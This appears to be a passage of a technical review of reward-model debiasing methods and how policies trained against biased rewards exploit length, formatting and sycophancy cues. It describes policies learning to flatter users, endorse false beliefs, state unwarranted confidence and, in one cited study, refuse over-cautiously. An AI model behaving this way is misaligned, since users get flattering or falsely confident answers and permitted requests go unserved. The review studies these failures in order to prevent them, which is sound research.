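RRM (robust reward model training), which Liu, Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds comparisons between responses that were written for other prompts. It labels these comparisons as ties because a response that doesn't answer the question shouldn't win for being long or well formatted.

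Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, extend this approach in a method called Crome. It adds two kinds of pair:

- *Causal pairs* differ in one aspect of quality. A language model first lists what makes an answer to the question good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites a good answer to make it worse in that respect, or a poor answer to make it better, and the better version gets the "chosen" label.
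- *Neutral pairs* attach two existing answers to an unrelated question, with a target probability of 0.5 for each.

Crome then keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. The developer doesn't have to specify which cues are spurious, because the rewriting targets only quality.

A reward model trained on neutral pairs of this kind could still learn to favour the longer of two relevant responses while giving every irrelevant response the same low score. Those equal scores would minimise the loss on the neutral pairs. Whether training produces this behaviour would have to be tested, but a tie between two relevant responses would rule it out.

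Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raises average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% in safety and 7.2% in reasoning. Like other RewardBench results, these gains are limited evidence about whether a reward model relies on shortcuts. Crome's better results on reWordBench are more relevant because that benchmark alters the inputs. According to Wang and colleagues, Crome's evaluation does not include RM-Bench.

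Moya, Semendinger and colleagues proposed tie training in 2026, which keeps the original question and changes the surface of the response. They prove that adding such ties reduces reliance on the cue in simple models with small margins. However, every tie adds computation, even when the model already scores both responses equally.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues address this in October 2026 by selecting the ties with the largest absolute margins. They first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then use it to score every candidate tie. Large margins matter for two reasons. The model's error on the tie is bigger, so the pull is stronger. A large margin also suggests that the tie varies the cues on which the model relies most. If the cue differences follow a bell curve with the same shape as in the training data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

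$$m\tanh(m/2)$$

On average, a tie with a margin of 2 should then help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5, but an individual tie with a large margin can still increase reliance on a cue. The estimate also describes the effect of adding a small amount of weight, whereas actual training gives the ties full weight.

They tested the rule with DPO on a 1-billion-parameter language model. In one task, the model chose between hotels, and seven irrelevant details predicted the better hotel in training but the worse one in testing. In the other task, they inserted emojis into real responses to safety prompts. The safe response in each pair usually got more emojis in training and fewer in testing.

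| Ties added | Hotel accuracy | Emoji accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On the hotel data, 300 selected ties beat 750 random ones. In a small neural reward model trained on synthetic features, 500 selected ties beat 1,500 random ones.

The researchers inserted the cues in these experiments themselves, so they could build exact ties by replacing hotel details or deleting emojis. Exact ties are not guaranteed in natural preference data, and Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ones there and how many to use.

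### What DynaCF's extra pairs show about ties

When DynaCF strips the headings from a chosen response, it measures the difference in score between the two versions. This is the same quantity as the margin of a tie between a response and its rewrite. When the difference is large, DynaCF gives the original pair less weight, while tie training trains the model to score the two versions equally.

DynaCF scored slightly lower when Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained on the rewrites. Each extra pair set a stripped chosen response against the original rejected response and labelled the stripped version as the winner. Because these pairs were not ties, the lower score doesn't show that adding ties would hurt.

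The two give very different results in the four-group illustration. Suppose a developer shortens the chosen response in all 75 longer-chosen pairs until it matches the rejected one in length. The new pairs have no length difference, so they don't directly affect the length coefficient. The better response wins 60 of them and loses 15, which a quality coefficient of 1.39 already fits, so with these numbers neither coefficient changes. Labeling each of the same 75 rewrites as a tie with its original would lower the length coefficient from 1.10 to 0.48.

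If DynaCF's scores fell because its rules delete useful content, ties built with the same rules could do more harm. The label in DynaCF's extra pair is still right if the stripped response loses some useful content but remains better than the rejected one. A tie, however, labels the two versions as equally good, so any loss of useful content makes it wrong.

### Penalising the cue in the loss

PRISM, from NeurIPS 2025, adds terms to the loss instead of adding pairs. (It has no connection to the preference dataset of the same name.) Ye and colleagues have the developer name the shortcuts and measure each one in every response, with a simple count for length or a language-model judge for tone. The loss on a pair with margin $m$ is then

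$$-\log\sigma(m-\lambda_1 K)+\lambda_2 R$$

$K$ measures how similar the two responses' surface cues are. It is 1 when the cues match exactly and approaches 0 when they differ greatly. $R$ is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each cue across a batch. The two $\lambda$ values set the strength of each term.

The first term acts much like a sample weight. With an illustrative $\lambda_1$ of 1 and a margin of 1, a pair with matching cues has a prediction error of 0.5, compared with 0.27 for a pair with very different cues, so the matched pair has almost twice as much influence on training. This is reasonable because length cannot explain a preference between two responses of the same length. But $K$ does not depend on which response has more of the cue, so counter-shortcut pairs lose as much relative influence as pairs that favour the shortcut.

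The second term targets the cue directly, but zero correlation is the wrong goal when good responses tend to be longer. In the four-group illustration, the better response is the longer one in 65% of comparisons, so a model that scored only quality would have a correlation of 0.3 with length. Forcing that correlation to zero would require a length coefficient of −0.3 times the quality coefficient. A moderate penalty does not push the length coefficient that far, so the developer has to tune the penalty's strength.

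Ye and colleagues report that PRISM improves accuracy on several preference datasets that differ from the training data, and that policies trained with it depend less on shortcuts.

### Editing the trained reward model

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits a finished reward model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, each time the model scores a response. It does not change the data or the training. The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates those activations into a large dictionary of features, of which only a few dozen are active at a time.

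1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 responses in Markdown, along with plain versions that have the same words and no formatting marks.
2. For each feature, the method measures how much more active it is on the Markdown version. It ranks features by the average difference divided by how much that difference varies, and keeps the top ten.
3. Whenever the reward model scores a response, the method sets those ten features to zero, translates the result back into activations, and lets the remaining layers continue.

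One of the features responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. Most of the features associated with formatting are in the second to fourth layers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) also traces bias mainly to neurons in early layers.

On six published reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, SteerRM raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points and lowered it on Easy pairs by 5.1. Accuracy on Normal pairs fell slightly for all six models. SteerRM's features respond to Markdown, so they should do little for the third of Hard comparisons that pair a concise right answer with a detailed, unformatted wrong one. Patterning's three-part weights acted mostly on length, so the two methods may correct different parts of the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy.

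Sun and colleagues argue that the autoencoder is essential, because a simpler edit left the reward models with an overall accuracy of only 48 to 60%. That edit subtracts the same vector, the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, from every response, whether or not the response has any formatting. In a linear model, this would shift all rewards equally and change no rankings. A fairer alternative removes only the part of each response's activations that lies along that vector. According to Wang and colleagues, Fein and colleagues (2026) use an edit of this type to remove several biases.

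Editing can also overcorrect. When Sun and colleagues took the ten features found in one reward model and suppressed them in another, Tulu 3, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy fell by 10 points. In a third model, URM, suppressing the same features shrank the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from 30.2 points to 4.8 and slightly raised overall accuracy.

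### Curating far more data

Skywork-Reward-V2 selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, partly by hand and partly automatically. This resembles down-weighting because the 14 million discarded pairs in effect got a weight of zero. But a pool that large is much more likely than a smaller one to contain enough counter-shortcut pairs to keep.

Wang and colleagues describe the resulting reward models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, as state of the art on RM-Bench in robustness to length and formatting. But curation on this scale has not removed every bias. Fein and colleagues examined five reward models, including the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and found persistent preferences related to length, sycophancy and the style of particular chat models.

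### RM-Bench scores before and after

DynaCF, patterning and SteerRM all have RM-Bench results with and without the remedy. The accuracies below are percentages, and the gap is Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy.

| Method and reward model | Training data | Seeds | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | HelpSteer3, 40,476 pairs | Not stated | 91.3 → 91.1 | 74.4 → 78.2 | 41.3 → 50.0 | 50.0 → 41.1 | 12%, from throughput |
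| DynaCF, Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3, 40,476 pairs | Not stated | 90.3 → 90.4 | 76.6 → 78.0 | 49.8 → 54.4 | 40.5 → 36.0 | 13%, from throughput |
| Patterning, three-part, Gemma 2 9B | Skywork, 74,508 pairs | 5 | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 45.2 → 17.0 | About 2,000 GPU-hours, then retraining |
| Patterning, three-part, milder, Gemma 2 9B | Skywork, 74,508 pairs | 5 | 87.6 → 80.8 | 70.6 → 69.8 | 42.4 → 51.5 | 45.2 → 29.3 | Retraining for each new target |
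| Patterning, fifteen-part, Gemma 2 9B | Skywork, 74,508 pairs | 5 | 87.6 → 82.0 | 70.6 → 71.2 | 42.4 → 52.6 | 45.2 → 29.4 | Retraining for each new target |
| SteerRM, average of six Llama 3.1 8B models | Differs by model | No training | 88.1 → 83.0 | 74.2 → 73.1 | 46.2 → 53.5 | 41.9 → 29.5 | 500 synthetic pairs, plus the autoencoder at every scoring |
| SteerRM, one Gemma 2 2B model | That model's own | No training | 87.6 → 83.3 | 68.2 → 68.1 | 39.1 → 44.8 | 48.5 → 38.5 | As above |

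A smaller gap is not always an improvement, because the gap also shrinks when a model gets more Easy pairs wrong. DynaCF's 4B model closed 8.9 points of its gap while keeping its Easy accuracy. Three-part patterning closed 28.2 points, but half of that came from lower Easy accuracy. A reward model that guessed at random would have no gap. The crude activation edit came close to random guessing on one of the six Llama models, where it cut the gap from 40.3 points to −2.8 by reducing accuracy to between 46% and 50% on every split.

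The odds calculation used for DynaCF and patterning avoids part of this problem because it compares Hard with Normal. For the SteerRM average, unfavourable style divided the odds of a correct ranking by 2.4, down from 3.3. This drop is larger than DynaCF's and smaller than three-part patterning's, but only DynaCF clearly raised Normal accuracy.

### Why these results do not rank the methods

The choice of reward model may affect results as much as the choice of remedy. SteerRM's six main models share a base architecture and size, but their gaps before the edit ranged from 30.2 to 58.0 points, and their gains on Hard ranged from 3.4 to 10.3. That spread is as large as many of the differences between methods.

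Wang and colleagues quote SteerRM's results beside their own on two similar base models, and each method gained more on one of them. On Gemma 2 2B, patterning gained 16.0 points on Hard and SteerRM gained 5.7. On Llama 3.1 8B, patterning gained 2.8 points and SteerRM gained 9.2. The reward models in each comparison were trained differently, and patterning used weights computed on Gemma 2 9B, while SteerRM used an autoencoder made for each base model.

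The methods also differed in their access to the benchmark. Patterning computes its weights from losses on RM-Bench, whereas SteerRM's main results use 500 separately written pairs. When Sun and colleagues chose the features from RM-Bench responses instead, the Hard gain on one Llama model rose from 9.2 to 13.2 points. That is close to patterning's 14.2 on Gemma 2 9B, so much of the apparent difference between the methods could come from their different access to RM-Bench.

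A fair comparison would use the same base model and the same pairs for each method. DynaCF's experiments include no other debiasing method, and Wang and colleagues quote SteerRM's scores without running it on their own reward model.

Two experiments described earlier compare reweighting with an alternative on the same data. Xie and colleagues tested NormBT against a penalty on extreme rewards, and Driss and colleagues compared two uses for trusted pairs. Neither experiment measured reliance on style.

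### When each remedy has the better case

Down-weighting is most attractive when the dataset already contains a reasonable number of counter-shortcut pairs and many of its labels are wrong because of the cue. It needs no new labels, and if it finds the wrong ones it can make the model score quality more accurately, which ties can't do. Patterning and trusted sets don't require rewriting responses either, so they suit cues that are hard to edit, such as sycophancy. Changing a response from agreeing with the user to correcting the user changes what it claims, so the two versions are rarely equally good, as a tie requires.

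Ties are probably the better remedy when almost every good response in the data also has the cue and a developer can remove the cue without changing the content. Emojis and bold type are easy to remove this way. Length is harder, because a much shorter answer usually leaves something out. Crome's causal pairs may help with length, since they can vary accuracy while keeping the length about the same.

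A penalty like PRISM's suits cues that a developer can measure but not edit. SteerRM is the only one of these methods that needs neither the training data nor a new training run, so it is the natural choice for someone using a reward model that another organisation trained. However, it needs an autoencoder for that model's architecture, and its main results concern formatting. In a smaller test, adding polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0%.

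A developer can also combine remedies. DynaCF already scores stripped versions of many chosen responses, and Moya, Matlia and colleagues select ties by the same difference in score between the original and the altered version. A developer running DynaCF could therefore take the stripped versions whose scores shift most, check that they keep the content, and add them as ties with the originals without scoring anything new.

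## Do better benchmark scores show that the shortcut is gone?

RM-Bench tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but a policy trained against that reward model generates new ones. Training pushes the policy towards whatever earns the highest reward, including kinds of response that appear in no benchmark pair. A reward model can therefore improve on Hard pairs while a policy trained against it still learns to flatter or bluff.

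Training usually rewards the policy for high scores and penalises it for drifting from its starting point, the reference policy. If $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the exponential factor among the reference policy's responses. Because the factor is exponential, a behaviour with a lower average reward can still become more common if a few of the responses that show it get very high rewards.

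Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reference policy endorses a user's false belief in 10% of its responses and corrects it in the rest. The rewards of the corrections follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The endorsements score one point lower on average, but their standard deviation is 1.5. In a random pair, the reward model scores the correction higher 71% of the time, and a benchmark would count that in its favour. Training has a different effect at each strength:

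| Optimization strength ($1/\beta$) | Share of responses that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 61% |

Mild training makes this policy slightly less sycophantic, but strong training makes it sycophantic most of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N selection, which picks the response that the reward model scores highest out of N. There, the factor depends on a response's rank, and this dependence gets steeper as N increases.

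### Same scores, different outcomes

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a developer removes one bias from a reward. They compare the policies trained on the old and new rewards to see whether true quality changed and whether any other spurious cue changed.

If quality rises and the other cues don't change, the removal succeeded. If quality rises but another cue also changes, the result is a *contaminated success*. If another cue changes and quality doesn't rise, the result is *bias substitution*. If quality falls and the other cues don't change, the fix overcorrected.

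No score computed on fixed benchmark pairs can always tell these outcomes apart, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response. The proof is an example with three features, which we can call length, confidence and correctness. True quality depends only on correctness. The original reward adds up all three features, and the fix removes length from the sum.

Now take four reference policies whose responses combine the features in different ways. When the policy loses its reward for length, it also loses whatever tended to come with length in its own responses. With $\beta=1$, the changes are:

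| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful removal |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The benchmark gives the same scores in all four rows, because both rewards and all the benchmark responses are the same.

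In the substitution row, confidence falls. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another spurious cue as substitution, including a decrease, so the term covers a policy that shows less of both cues, which few people would call substitution. The theorem also holds for the ordinary meaning of the word, because changing the correlation between length and confidence from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5 and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged.

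The result assumes that training reaches the ideal policy given by the formula, that someone has specified which cues are spurious, and that the benchmark responses come from a different source than the reference policy. If they came from the reference policy, a developer who knew $\beta$ could weight them by the exponential factor and estimate the outcome without training anything. That estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy often produces responses that the reference policy almost never produces.

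The theorem also shows only that identical scores can accompany different outcomes, not how often they do. Benchmarks are still somewhat informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under policy training.

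A companion theorem states that measuring quality and the other cues on the trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is true almost by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. Its practical use is to list what to measure. A developer still needs a trustworthy measure of quality, and the test can rule out substitution onto another cue only if the developer measured that cue.

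### Does the argument cover reweighted data?

The theorem covers edits that subtract a cue's estimated contribution from a finished reward. Lamparth and colleagues discuss retraining on changed data only for DPO, where the policy and its implicit reward change together. They expect the impossibility result to extend to that case but do not prove it. The policy test applies in both cases because it only compares the policies before and after the change.

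The extension looks easier for a separate reward model like DynaCF's or patterning's. The proof requires two reward functions, regardless of how the developer got from one to the other. In the four-group illustration, a weight of 1/3 on every pair with a longer chosen response removed the length coefficient and changed nothing else, just as subtracting length from the finished reward would have done. So the theorem already covers at least some reweighted reward models.

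Reweighting also creates a second way for other cues to replace the one being removed, because retraining fits every coefficient again. Subtracting one cue leaves the reward's measured reliance on the others unchanged on the benchmark's responses. In the illustration, down-weighting the better-and-longer pairs also weakened the reliance on quality, so other cues can have more influence on the reward. A benchmark can detect this change if it tests for the cue in question, but RM-Bench covers only length and formatting.

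Halving every reward changes no rankings, so accuracy stays the same, but the policy trains as if $\beta$ had doubled. A reweighted reward model with smaller rewards could therefore appear harder to exploit just because the policy trained on it changes less. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of the rewards on a fixed set of responses before and after reweighting.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

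Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and shifts the model towards those that score above the group's average. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran four seeds at each penalty setting for 600 steps, sampling four responses per prompt.

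They then asked the trained policies 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. Brackets give 95% intervals:

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
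| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59, 0.62] | 0.61 [0.59, 0.63] | 0.62 [0.60, 0.63] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53, 0.58] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.52] |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 [0.71, 0.74] | 0.71 [0.67, 0.74] | 0.65 [0.62, 0.69] |

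With the larger penalty, responses became shorter as intended, but the policy gave far more wrong answers and stated slightly more confidence in them. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both problems. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

The harm to accuracy is clearer than its cause. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of the increase, and confidence rose only slightly. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging and that the reward model scores the resulting confident responses higher than their quality warrants. They did not measure whether the reward model gave these responses higher scores for their confidence. They also did not check whether the policy refused more questions, though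 they think this unlikely.

The penalty was also strong relative to the increase in length it had to correct. Without it, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the set-up cut them off at 256. The smaller penalty returned responses to about their starting length, with no statistically clear loss of accuracy. Accuracy clearly fell only when responses were down to 170 tokens, well below the starting length. Forcing a policy to write less than it did before training is different from removing a learned preference for length, and resembles the overcorrection that a sample weight of 0.1 caused in the four-group illustration.

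The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The theory defines quality and drift on the training prompts, which here came from the UltraFeedback dataset, but the experiment measured accuracy and confidence on TriviaQA. The experiment is good evidence that pressure on length can damage something else, but it doesn't show that a reward model retrained on reweighted pairs would cause the same kind of damage.

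Sycophancy did not change significantly. The untrained policy already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when a user questioned them, which left little room for an increase.

According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested the same kind of penalty on three other models and found a different side effect, over-cautious refusals late in training. This matters for DynaCF because its gains on safety prompts may come from a reward model that favours short refusals.

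### Published fixes under best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection is a way to see what a reward model favours among many responses, and it takes less compute. Lamparth and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and used five reward models to select among them, with and without two published length fixes. The prompts were 512 general requests from AlpacaEval and 807 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

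The first fix, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled the AlpacaEval responses to all prompts, the fix cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection only compares responses to the *same* prompt, and within prompts the size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. It ended up negative in four of the five reward models, favouring shorter responses, whereas on GSM8K it was positive in all five.

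The correction had mixed and mostly small effects on quality. On AlpacaEval, the corrected reward models' choices beat the original models' choices between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. On GSM8K, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the other four changed by less than a percentage point. Lamparth and colleagues applied the correction at its standard strength, without tuning it for each reward model.

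The second fix comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Reward Bias Substitution*. The fix finds and removes the direction in the reward model's last layer that separates long from short responses to the same prompt. Within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval moved towards zero for all five reward models. Four then selected better responses, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%, but the fifth had a win rate of only 46.2%. Lamparth and colleagues did not track other cues in the selected responses, so some substitution could have occurred even in the four models that improved.

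RM-Bench avoids the pooling mistake because it always compares responses to the same prompt. But its concise and detailed chat answers differ by about 300 tokens, and GPT-4o wrote both. Sixty-four samples from a single policy usually differ in subtler ways, so a reward model that ignores the large differences might still respond to the small ones.

### What published work measures

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none had enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without another taking its place. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only in the best-of-N tests above. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track a stated list of other cues. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on policy quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's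 responses.

The paper cites patterning but not DynaCF, and neither would meet its standard. Both were evaluated by accuracy on fixed pairs, which can't show how a policy would respond to the rewards. NormBT's best-of-N test went beyond fixed pairs, but another reward model judged the answers. Qu and colleagues compared policies directly using win rates, which measure whether people or a judge would prefer the new answers but not which cues changed.

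### When the longer answer is right

One of the five works in which quality fell is close to reweighting. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu et al., 2025) tested length-balanced data and a reward model with separate outputs for length and content. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall preference accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

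Some of those failures may be intended. Annotators sometimes choose the longer response because they like length, and in those cases a debiased reward model should rank the shorter one higher. But a request for a full list of side effects or a complete proof needs a long answer, and a reward model trained to ignore length may not penalize a short answer for what it leaves out.

Preference data can't fully separate bias toward longer answers from a preference for real completeness. In the four-group illustration, the weight of 1/3 is right only if the whole length coefficient of 1.10 is bias. If 0.4 of it reflects real completeness, the right weight is about 0.5. The same labels are consistent with both explanations, so a developer needs outside evidence, for instance from experts who check what each answer omits.

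RM-Bench provides little evidence that the shortcut is gone, because it does not test whether a reward model prefers a complete correct answer to a correct one that skips half of what the user requested. A benchmark could test this with pairs of accurate responses that differ in coverage, plus control pairs in which the longer response adds only padding.

Lamparth and colleagues also propose a way to tell an excessive correction from a mistaken one. The developer applies the fix at several strengths and measures policy quality at each. If a weaker version beats the original reward, the full version was too strong. If every strength makes the policy worse, the cue probably carried useful information. The same test would work with DynaCF's $\gamma$ or patterning's $\alpha$. It might have exposed patterning's low weights on helpful answers paired with short refusals, if the test prompts included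 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Cues that no rewriting rule isolates

Rewriting a response to remove its agreement with a false claim always makes the response more accurate too, so a shift in reward would not show which change caused it.

One solution is to ask the same factual question with no opinion attached, with a correct opinion, and with an incorrect one. If accuracy drops only when the opinion is incorrect, the policy is deferring to the user, whereas low accuracy in all three versions means it lacks the knowledge. Shapira and colleagues make the same distinction by counting only agreement with a false belief conveyed in the prompt.

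Probes like the one in *One Bias After Another* don't need an edited response, because they work on the reward model's activations, but they do need contrasting examples. If all the sycophantic examples are also false, the probe may find a direction for falsehood, and removing that direction would remove something valuable. Using examples in which the user is right as often as wrong would reduce this risk.

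Reducing one cue can also affect another that seems unrelated. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other users. Responses that endorsed the writer were on average 124.5 characters (roughly twenty words) shorter, after accounting for the model and the post. Telling someone they were wrong seems to take more explaining. A reward model retrained to favour shorter answers could therefore also slightly favour endorsement.

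This is a correlation, and in two of the eight models the endorsing responses were not shorter. The researchers also found no reliable link between length and each model's separate yes-or-no verdict on the author. Still, a developer who corrects for length has reason to measure sycophancy afterwards, even if the method makes no reference to it.

Some cues are even harder to anticipate. Lamparth and colleagues also describe an audit by Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) of the same Skywork reward model that they used for GRPO. In that audit, the model preferred 10 of 17 candidate features that a strong language model judged undesirable, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. Neither DynaCF's rules nor RM-Bench's three styles would reveal a preference for invented details.

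### A test for a reweighted reward model

The following test would show whether a reweighted reward model improves the responses that people actually get.

1. Train at least five reward models with the weights and five without, using the same base model and pairs. For DynaCF, add runs with shuffled weights, the most important of its missing controls.
2. Choose the cues before seeing any results. Length, stated confidence, sycophancy and refusals belong on the list, along with something that the method never targeted, such as invented details.
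3. Collect about 500 prompts. Include factual questions with and without a user's opinion, requests that need long answers, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.
4. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from two reference policies of different model families. Let every reward model choose from the same candidates, with N set to 4, 16 and 64.
5. Train policies against the reward models, and compare them at equal distances from the reference policy so that differences in reward scale don't decide the result.
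6. Judge correctness with known answers, unit tests or experts, and report it beside the change in every cue.

The range of N matters because a reward model can look safe under light selection but fail under heavy selection, as in the sycophancy example. Using two reference policies addresses the theorem directly because its four outcomes differ only in the reference policy.

If length, confidence and sycophancy are all the same as with the unweighted reward model, the benchmark gain did not carry over to the policy. If length falls but confidence or sycophancy rises, the result is either substitution or a contaminated success, and checking correctness will show which. A method that passes has avoided substitution among the listed cues, but may still have caused substitution with a cue that isn't on the list.

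A result should count as "stays the same" only if its uncertainty is small, and four policy runs may not be enough to show that. In the GRPO experiment, the interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 5 points wide without a penalty but 23 points wide at the highest penalty. Based on that spread, narrowing the wider interval to ±5 points would take around 20 runs.

Best-of-N selection takes much less computation than policy training, so it makes sense to do it first. Five hundred prompts with 64 responses each give 32,000 responses per reference policy, which can be reused for every reward model. One pass through HelpSteer3 trains on about 81,000 responses, and training on a response takes perhaps three to four times as much computation as scoring it. If the responses have similar lengths, scoring all 32,000 with a reward model would take about a tenth of the computation needed to train it. Developers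 could then run policy training only for reward models that still look better at N = 64.
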